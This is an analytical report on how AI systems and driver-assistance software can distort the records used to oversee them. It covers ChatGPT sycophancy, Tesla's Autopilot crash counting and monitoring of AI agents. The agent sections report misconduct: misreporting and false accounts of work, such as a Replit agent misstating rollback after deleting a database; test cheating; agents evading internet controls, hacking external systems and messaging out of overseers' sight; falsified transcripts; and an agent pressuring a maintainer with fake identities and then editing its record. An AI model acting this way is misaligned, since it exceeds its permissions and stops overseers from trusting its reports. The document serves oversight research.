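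Some people check for flattery on purpose. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Users described submitting ideas they knew were bad, comparing answers with other sources and noticing that ChatGPT reversed its position when they rephrased a question. People who post about flattery have already noticed it, so the study can't show how many others have not.

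Some people on the same forum wanted affirmation, especially those dealing with trauma or isolation. Noshin and colleagues argue that eliminating affirmation entirely may be a mistake. You can't tell from a thumbs-up whether the affirmation helped, because the user may be just as grateful when it didn't.

This suggests that a company can treat each thumbs-down as a report to investigate, and compare the topics and groups these reports come from. But it should not take a high approval rate as evidence that answers are safe, particularly after training the model to raise that rate.

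### Delayed follow-up and expert review

One alternative is to ask a random sample of users about the advice weeks later, when they have had time to see its results. This could catch many messages and decisions that people come to regret. It would work less well for false beliefs, since most users in whom Sharma and colleagues found them still held them at the end of the conversation. OpenAI's plan to measure long-term satisfaction would therefore not be enough on its own. The questions also have to cover events, such as whether the user fell out with friends or lost money.

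Follow-up also takes time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or about one every ten weeks, so a three-month study would often end after the version being tested had been replaced, though its results could still guide later versions. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People chose how much to use ChatGPT, so heavy use may be a result of their difficulties as well as a cause. Even so, the finding is a reason not to take more use as a sign of benefit.

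Expert review worked better than the metrics in April 2025, but the experts' doubts did not stop the launch. A company can avoid repeating this by deciding in advance what happens when reviewers object. It could, for example, delay the launch until someone has designed a test for the problem. Reviewers will sometimes be wrong, and the company will then delay a good update.

Experts also read slowly, and at a rate of 0.076%, someone who reads 1,000 random conversations has a 47% chance of finding no severe case. Reviewers therefore need a classifier to pick out risky conversations, plus a random sample of the rest to see what the classifier misses. Experts can also help define a good answer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. OpenAI reports that this reduced responses falling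 short of its standards by 65–80%.

### Tests for sycophancy

Since users may not notice flattery, researchers test for it directly. The benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used show three ways to do this:

- SycEval asks a factual question, objects to the model's correct answer with increasingly forceful arguments and counts how often the model gives in.
- A test by Ethan Perez and colleagues describes a user's background and opinions, and checks whether the model takes the user's side.
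- ELEPHANT includes personal conflicts told from both sides. A model that tells each party they did nothing wrong is flattering at least one of them.

Agreeing with a user is often right, however, so a test that penalises all agreement would reward a model for being contrary. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore wrote 3,298 messages and labelled in advance whether each user's claim deserved agreement. Their AI grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points when a profile of the user appeared just before the question. A test that leaves out a chatbot's memory can therefore understate how much the chatbot flatters people who have used it for months.

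OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also graded a random sample of answers to real users and found that sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users. Grading the answers is a much better check than user approval because it doesn't depend on the user noticing the flattery.

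But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, and the card does not say whether a different grader produced the test results. If the same grader did both, the model may have learned to score well with that grader, just as the April version had learned to win users' approval. AI graders can reward flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with grading instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and with randomly chosen values the rate rose in some cases and fell in others.

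Outside experts also judged GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, but some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told employees in October 2025 that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

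## Tesla's Autopilot: a system that switches off before the crash is counted

A car crash is much harder to overlook than a harmful answer from ChatGPT, which the user may never find out was harmful. But somebody still has to decide whether to count the crash against the car's software, and that decision depends on what the software was doing at the time.

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system on the 0-to-5 scale set by the engineering society SAE. It can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving, at least under some conditions, and US regulators call it an automated driving system.

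### What the car records

Nearly all new cars in the United States have an event data recorder, which stores data such as the car's speed in the last seconds before a crash. A Tesla also keeps detailed logs and camera video, and sends some data to the company over the mobile network.

No federal rule requires a car to record whether its Level 2 system was on. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, describes two crashes in early 2024 that show the problem. Fords using a system called BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. One car's BlueCruise module stored nothing about the crash, and the other's stored only the two seconds before it. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established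 that BlueCruise was on. Investigators therefore depend on records that the system's maker designed and holds, much as the overseers of an AI agent often depend on the agent's account of its work.

### Sixteen crashes

In August 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to investigate why Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. The crashes injured 15 people and killed one. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

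Some reports turned this average into a claim about every crash. Futurism wrote that Autopilot had stopped less than a second before impact in the 16 crashes, whereas Fortune (2022) kept the words "on average". The average would also be under a second (0.97) if Autopilot had switched off half a second before impact in 15 of the crashes and eight seconds before in the other. NHTSA's summary does not give the times for individual crashes.

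A driver can do very little in one second. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites, drivers who had just looked away from the road took 1.5 to 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard. But the drivers who crashed could have acted earlier, since the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds in the crashes with video. In the eleven crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

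All eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel, which is how Autopilot checked whether they were paying attention. Nine of the cars had shown no attention warning before the last minute before the crash, and four of those showed none at all during their final stretch on Autopilot. So by Autopilot's measure, most of these drivers were attentive.

### Two ways to count

Suppose there are 100 crashes a year (an invented figure) in cars that used Autopilot at some point on the journey. Suppose Tesla then releases an update that makes Autopilot switch off slightly earlier when a collision is unavoidable, and nothing else changes.

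| When Autopilot was last on | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| At impact | 60 | 10 |
| Less than 1 second before | 20 | 70 |
| 1 to 30 seconds before | 10 | 10 |
| More than 30 seconds before | 10 | 10 |
| Count if Autopilot must be on at impact | 60 | 10 |
| Count if Autopilot was on in the last 30 seconds | 90 | 90 |

If a crash counts only when Autopilot is on at impact, the update appears to prevent 50 crashes, although the same crashes still happen. The number of crashes in which Autopilot was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact does not change.

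NHTSA uses the 30-second count. Since 2021, a standing order has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), also includes crashes in which the driver tried to switch the system on during that time and failed. To keep a crash out of this count, Autopilot would have to switch off more than 30 seconds ahead. A car travelling at 70 miles per hour is then still over half a mile from the point of impact, so software that could predict the crash that early could slow the car instead.

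The window also covers crashes in which the driver switched the system off by accident. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it identified 111 crashes in which the driver seemed to have turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, perhaps without noticing, while cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) examined 55 of these in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. A count limited to crashes with Autopilot fully on at impact would leave these out.

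The window also includes crashes that Autopilot had nothing to do with. For example, a driver might switch it off, drive by hand for 20 seconds and then hit another car. NHTSA therefore has to examine the cases it collects. Of the 956 alleged Autopilot crashes it reviewed, it excluded 165 because another vehicle was at fault, 81 because they were unrelated to Autopilot or happened when it was not fully on, and 131 because the evidence was unclear.

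IIHS (2026), a research institute funded by car insurers, has asked NHTSA to keep the 30-second test for deciding which crashes to include, but also to record the level of automation in use immediately before impact. Researchers could then separate out the crashes in which a person was driving by then.

### Why Autopilot switched off

Safety advocates criticised the late switch-off as an attempt to evade liability, according to Streetsblog's *Fed. AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety*. If Autopilot is off at the moment of impact, Tesla can truthfully say so, and many people will conclude that the driver was to blame. Futurism noted that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, liked to circulate crash reports that seemed to clear Autopilot.

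Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Streetsblog a more innocent explanation. He said it was perfectly normal for engineers to make some functions stop just before a collision. Cruise control should stop because it keeps the car moving, whereas automatic emergency braking should continue. Emergency braking intervened in about half of NHTSA's sixteen crashes, as expected if only some functions had stopped.

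The published evidence does not show that Tesla intended to avoid blame. NHTSA measured when Autopilot switched off but did not say why, and it did not accuse Tesla of choosing the timing for that purpose in either its 2022 summary or its 2024 report. Drivers may have caused some of the switch-offs, since Autosteer turns off when a driver steers by hand, and some drivers steered only in the last second. Electrek reported that in a filmed test at about 40 miles per hour, Autopilot appeared to switch itself off a fraction of a second before impact. But an automatic shutdown does not show whether Tesla chose the timing to avoid blame. Finding that out would probably require internal documents about why engineers chose it.

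Tesla also had little to gain statistically from a late switch-off. Electrek points out that the test crash would still count as an Autopilot crash, because it came within five seconds of Autopilot's use, and NHTSA's window is 30 seconds. A late switch-off could still help Tesla in a news story or a courtroom, but the motive doesn't affect the regulator's count, because the crash is reportable either way.

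### Crashes that Tesla's remote data missed

A time window helps only if somebody learns of the crash. NHTSA found that Tesla was unaware of some crashes involving Autopilot, including severe ones. A Tesla can send crash data only if it has mobile reception and the crash has not damaged its antenna. Tesla also mostly receives data on crashes that set off a pyrotechnic safety device, such as an airbag, a seat-belt tightener or the bonnet mechanism that protects pedestrians.

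In 2021, only 18% of the crashes reported to US police set off an airbag. If Autopilot crashes followed the same pattern, about 180 in every 1,000 would set off an airbag, and Tesla's remote data would miss most of the other 820. The gap could therefore be large, but NHTSA did not estimate Tesla's recording rate. It may differ from 18% because that figure covers all kinds of cars and driving nationwide, and because a seat-belt tightener can fire without an airbag.

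The gap also affects the crash rates that Tesla publishes for driving with and without Autopilot, since these usually count only crashes that set off such a device. The rates may be a reasonable measure of violent crashes, apart from those that go unreported because of broken antennas or poor reception, but they are a poor guide to crashes in general. Suppose Autopilot and manual driving each led to 100 crashes over the same distance, but airbags inflated in 15 of the Autopilot crashes and 30 of the manual ones. Autopilot would look twice as safe as manual driving, or twice as dangerous if the two numbers were reversed.

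NHTSA had no reliable rate, so it examined individual crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. For 109 crashes, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard, and in 59 of those the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023, before the investigation closed, Tesla filed a recall covering every model with Autopilot.

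This method can show that a system has a defect, but not how often the defect causes a crash. It also relies partly on Tesla, because NHTSA worked mainly from the company's own descriptions, videos and logs for the most recent 510 crashes. NHTSA also depended on Tesla when it investigated Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced Level 2 system. In a 2026 memo, NHTSA wrote that limits in how Tesla stored and labelled its data could have led the company to report too few crashes.

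### Why Tesla reports the most crashes

Tesla's remote data may be incomplete, but most other carmakers have much less. According to the NTSB, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. The carmaker with the second most reported 99, and nine reported fewer than ten each. Ford reported 35, and its remote data didn't include whether an airbag had inflated. Ford learned of one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes from a message board and of the other from the NTSB's inquiry.

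A carmaker that collects better data can look more dangerous. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes through remote data. Without those, it would have about 415, still four times as many as the next carmaker, so better data collection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The rest could come from the number of cars, how far people drive them with the system on, or how safe the system is. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against treating the reports as representative, and carmakers don't have to disclose how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel.

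The order also gives carmakers a reason not to look for crashes, because they have to report a crash only after they receive notice of it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* proposes that any company able to monitor its cars remotely be required to find reportable crashes. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of such crashes automatically and to record whether the system was on.

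### A narrower rule since June 2025

NHTSA's third amendment to the order took effect on 16 June 2025. Carmakers now have to report a Level 2 crash only if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. They no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle was towed, but they still do for automated driving systems. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA says it wanted to reduce the burden and concentrate on the kinds of reports that had been most useful in its safety reviews. The European Transport Safety Council criticised the change in *US weakens crash reporting requirements* (2025), but added that the EU had no such requirement for the Level 2 systems then on its market.

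Narrowing a reporting rule can make safety appear to improve. Suppose 1,000 Level 2 crashes a year met the old criteria, 300 of them only because a vehicle needed towing. If the same crashes happen the next year under the narrower rule, carmakers report 700, and crashes appear to have fallen by 30%. Even if every kind of crash becomes 20% more common, the number of reports still falls to 840.

An analyst can correct this by removing the towing-only crashes from the earlier years, if the old reports show which criteria each crash met. The comparison is then fair, but it covers only the more serious crashes. The new reports can't show whether towing-only crashes have increased.

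Growing use of Level 2 systems, by contrast, increases the number of reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers in the US market, says these features were in more than a quarter of new cars in the 2021 model year and available in roughly half by 2025. NHTSA expects about 3,704 Level 2 reports a year, whereas there were only about 2,900 in the four and a half years to December 2025, based on the NTSB's figures. So the number of reports could rise sharply under a rule that covers fewer kinds of crash, even if the systems are no more dangerous per mile.

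In March 2026 NHTSA proposed to collect the reports for three more years. It received 14 comments, most of them in favour. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wanted to end Level 2 reporting, arguing that the data are of limited use without mileage and that companies have to check far more crashes than they report. If the reporting continued, it wanted a window of five seconds instead of 30, in line with a United Nations regulation.

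A five-second window would still include crashes in which Autopilot switched off in the last second. It could miss crashes in which the driver took over, or accidentally cancelled Autopilot's steering, a little earlier. Of the 55 accidental overrides that NHTSA studied in detail, it could have missed up to 12.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) kept Level 2 reporting and the 30-second window. The agency said that drivers need time to take over and may be confused about whether the system is on. It added that changing the window could make it hard to compare new reports with old ones. NHTSA turned down requests to collect mileage because it uses the reports to spot possible defects, not to rank carmakers by safety. It can still ask a company for mileage during an investigation, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

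## AI agents that write the record of their own work

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as code, files and websites. When it finishes, it usually sends the user a message about what it did, and a busy user may read only that message. A Tesla writes no such account of its own driving, although crash investigators do depend on records that Tesla designed.

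An overseer who wants to know more can look at the work itself, the transcript (the record of the agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls), or records from other systems.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Example for an agent that fixes a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for the user | The agent | A message that the bug is fixed and all tests pass |
| Work and tests | The agent, unless somebody else supplies the tests | The changed code and the tests that check it |
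| Transcript | The software that runs the agent, though the agent supplies much of the text | Every command the agent issued and the reasoning before it |
| Outside records | Systems that the agent does not run | Network logs, backups, another company's server logs |

In ordinary use, an agent influences its summary and tests without any intent to deceive. A summary has to leave things out, and the agent's model determines what. Tests can repeat the agent's misunderstandings. Suppose a shop wants 10% off all orders above $100, and the agent takes this to mean $100 or more. It writes code that discounts an order of exactly $100 and a test that checks for that discount. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code. Someone who knows what the shop wanted could quickly find the mistake.

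Omissions like these may result from keeping the message short. If developers train agents on users' ratings, the agents can also learn to write reassuring summaries, as ChatGPT learned to flatter users.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. Tom's Hardware reported that on the ninth day he discovered the agent had deleted a live company database during a freeze on all changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

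In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him a database rollback was impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. But Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier state of a project, did work. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation had listed database changes among the things a rollback covers.

Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, he might have given up on data that he could still recover.

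According to SFist (2025), Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing reports and user data to cover up what had happened. Masad's post supports the claim that the agent deleted the data, but the allegation of a cover-up comes from Lemkin. The agent's confession does not settle the matter. Many news stories repeated its statement that it had "panicked", but this explanation came from the same model that had just given a false answer about the rollback. A language model asked to explain its behaviour will produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it matches the real cause. Lemkin also found lies or half-truths in an apology email he had earlier asked the agent to write.

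The stored data showed that the answer was false. In response, Replit automatically separated development databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures protect the data even if the agent's next report is wrong.

### Code that passes its tests

Tests can be misleading even when someone other than the agent wrote them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An automated grader runs tests to check whether an agent's fix works.

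METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written fixes to three projects. The fixes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They approved only 68% of the human-written fixes. To allow for this strictness, METR treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

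Even on this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader, give or take about 5 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. In some cases they objected only to the code's style, but in others the fix broke something else or did not solve the problem.

The gap partly reflects the conditions of the study. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected fix. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the problems, and newer models may well do better.

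A growing gap would matter more than a constant one to someone who monitors agents over time. The models' test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than their scores from the maintainers. If that continued, a dashboard of test results would exaggerate progress more every year. The evidence that the gap is growing is weak, because the difference is significant only at the 10% level. It also shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a very large margin of error, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out.

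### METR's catalogue of incidents

In June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent knowingly went beyond its task and deceived somebody about it. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if somebody applied it.

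The catalogue grew out of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The cases came from these sources:

- METR's own capability tests supplied 18. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review.
- Public documents supplied 24, which METR found with the help of an AI agent. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post.
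- Companies in the pilot shared two anonymously.

METR left out tests that researchers had designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it believes that most of the 24 public cases happened in real use.

Nearly half of the catalogue therefore comes from Anthropic's reports. That probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its agents behave, just as Tesla's large number of reported crashes partly reflects its better data. The severity scores also warrant some caution, because Claude Opus 4.7 assigned them for METR, and seven of the incidents come from that model's system card.

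Agents may be erasing evidence even though the catalogue contains no such cases, because a case is included only if somebody notices and describes it. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents and erase the evidence in 10 of them. If overseers catch half of the other 90 and none of the 10, the catalogue will contain 45 incidents and no erasures, although agents erased the evidence in 10% of all incidents.

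METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. The catalogue is better evidence for the narrower claim that agents sometimes deceive their users and that overseers can find such cases by reading the transcripts.

### The Hugging Face incident

That claim assumes the transcripts are accurate, which became harder to take for granted in the summer of 2026. In July, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to leave each other messages.

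OpenAI thinks the agents were mainly trying to cheat on tests that were too hard for them. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. During an earlier training run, the model had earned rewards for milder forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files. The company says this may have contributed, which would make the behaviour at least partly learned.

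*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were falsified in places, always on a small scale. These transcripts came from an extraordinary incident, so an overseer should not expect the same rate in everyday work. But overseers can no longer safely assume that a transcript is correct just because the software around the agent stored it.

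Missing records are even harder to interpret than false ones. *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the security firm Asymmetric Security studied related incidents, in which OpenAI agents had gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites, and could not determine whether the agents had deliberately concealed their activity. The headline is more definite about a cover-up than that finding. A trace may be missing because an agent deliberately removed it, because a service routinely deletes old data, or because nobody stored it, and the gap can look the same in all three cases.

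Transcripts were still among the best evidence in the Hugging Face case because they contain the agents' reasoning, which a network log can't record. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before returning to its goal, while others decided not to take part.

OpenAI did not use this evidence in time. It had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works, but did not run them on these tests. In late May, an internal team noticed unapproved internet access and messages between agents. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the staff who dealt with it did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and on 11 July they breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack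 on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI's security team began to investigate only on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity involving credentials.

The recording rate can be low even when a company stores everything. The relevant entries existed from May, but they did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible but probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring for the same kinds of behaviour. The tests also lacked protections that customers' agents have. When OpenAI later added ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software to similar tests, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons.

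### Unusual data transfers at the AI Security Institute

Nine days after OpenAI's alert, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, caught agents through a record the agents had not written themselves. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do.

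On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

They then searched all the runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unapproved actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the company's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the most serious case, the agent created several fake identities and used them to pressure a project maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world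 harm.

AISI could tell from the traffic record alone that something odd was happening on one machine, but not what the agent was trying to do. Staff learned that from the transcripts, which also led them to similar behaviour in other runs. Without the alert, perhaps nobody would have read the transcripts that week.

This case also included a record that the agent could rewrite. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity on the project's page to make it look harmless, which would have misled later visitors. The agents did not break out of AISI's test environment, so they had no comparable control over its security monitoring.

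General security monitoring, which AISI had not designed for these tests, detected the unapproved actions three days after they began on 25 July. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in the summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considered AISI's experiment reasonable practice but said it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a test.

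AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In a follow-up published in October 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers separately asked the model about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. A model's answers about its conduct are therefore a poor substitute for a record of what it did. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so it is unclear how much they would improve in real use.

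### Records outside the agent's reach

A network log that shows no violation can be much stronger evidence that none occurred than an agent's summary that mentions none. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks, and in 20 of them the agent contacts a computer it should have left alone. The agent's summary mentions this in 5 of the 20 cases. The company's network log flags 18 of the 20, along with 30 harmless tasks.

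| Source | Tasks with no warning | Forbidden contacts among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary | 995 | 15 | 1.5% |
| Network log | 952 | 2 | 0.2% |

Before looking at any evidence, the company would expect a forbidden contact in 2% of tasks. That estimate falls only to 1.5% if the summary shows no such contact, but to 0.2% if the log shows none.

Suppose the company trains the agent on user ratings, and the agent stops mentioning forbidden contacts because users dislike bad news. All 1,000 summaries are then reassuring, and the chance of a forbidden contact behind any one of them is back to 2%, so the company learns nothing about these contacts from reading a summary. The figures for the log stay the same, because the agent can change the log only by changing what it does on the network.

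The log also creates work for staff, who have to check 48 warnings to find 18 real cases. If they get tired of false alarms, they may start to ignore the warnings.

A network log also records only network activity, so it would not have exposed the false answer about Replit's rollback or the misunderstood discount, neither of which involved unusual traffic. Actions that resemble permitted ones are hard to identify too, because AISI had allowed internet access and could not treat every connection to a public website as suspicious. The log doesn't show why an agent made a connection, so an overseer usually needs the transcript to tell whether an odd one was a mistake or part of a plan.

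An agent may also gain access to a record that was previously out of its reach. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. If a company keeps its logs on such a system, an agent with administrator access might be able to change them. Overseers therefore have to consider what an agent could gain access to, as well as what it has permission to use.

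Even complete and accurate records help only if people search the right ones. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

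The search had overlooked another set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while preparing material for METR and found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned these for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others of similar or greater severity.

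That is reassuring about serious break-ins over the internet, which the search was designed to find. It is weaker evidence about other misconduct, because transcripts without signs of internet access never reached the second stage. The reviewer was also a Claude model and might share blind spots with the models it reviewed. Anthropic would probably have found the fourth incident later, or not at all, if it had not been preparing to share its transcripts with an outside organisation.

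### METR's review of Anthropic's safety case

Developers also use monitoring to argue that their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Those safeguards include automated monitoring of how Anthropic's staff use the models. The company judged the risk to be low, though its verdict was less favourable than in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

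Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

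They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had left out of the public report. Anthropic may have good reasons to keep such examples private, since a list of gaps in its monitoring could help someone exploit them. But without the examples, readers of the public report will tend to overestimate the monitoring, and they have no way to correct for this.

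An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. If monitoring does not improve with them, the same review could reach a different verdict within a year, even if nobody has observed a new incident.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they judged the monitoring only from the company's description of it. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact passages, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since announced a new policy on how much information independent evaluators can see, and the reviewers expect different terms for future reviews.

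## Monitoring designs compared: what each can detect, what it costs and how it fails

Overseers have eight main ways to keep a system from distorting the evidence about it, but no single one covers all of the records, people's reactions and outcomes.

| Design | Example | Protects | Main cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | Rechecking a support bot's tickets | Records and people | Reviewers' time | Too few checks to find rare failures |
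| Holdouts | Hiding risk scores from some doctors | Outcomes | Some people go without a useful system | The system affects the holdout too |
| Random approval of refused cases | Test loans, weighted to represent all refused applicants | Records | Losses on bad cases | Some kinds of case have no chance of approval |
| Causal adjustment | Correcting a hospital alert's accuracy for treatment | Outcomes | Detailed data on treatment | Doctors had reasons that nobody recorded |
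| Fixed counting rules | The 30-second window for Autopilot crashes | Records | Sorting out irrelevant cases | Nobody reports the case, or the rule changes |
| Outside audits | Automated YouTube accounts; browser extensions that rerank feeds | People, and records if the auditors keep their own | Money and access | The company changes the system during the audit |
| Delayed follow-up | Asking chatbot users about advice weeks later | People | Time | Users still believe the wrong answer |
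| Separately kept records | Network logs of AI agents | Records | False alarms | The log covers one kind of activity, or the agent gains access to it |

Overseers often need two of these designs together. Suppose a hospital shows a risk score to the doctors of 1,000 randomly chosen patients and hides it for another 1,000. Each group has 100 complications, so the score makes no difference. But doctors who see high scores order more tests, so 90 complications are discovered in their group and only 60 in the other. The score then seems to cause 30 complications. The random assignment was sound, but the recording rate differed between the groups. The hospital can correct for that by examining a random sample of patients from both groups in the same way.

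### How much a clean sample can prove

When reviewers check a random sample and find no failures, the true failure rate can still be above zero. If a system fails in a share $p$ of all cases, the chance that $n$ random checks find nothing is $(1-p)^n$. With 300 checks and a failure rate of 1%, that chance is 4.9%. So after 300 clean checks, an overseer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit is

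$$p < \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

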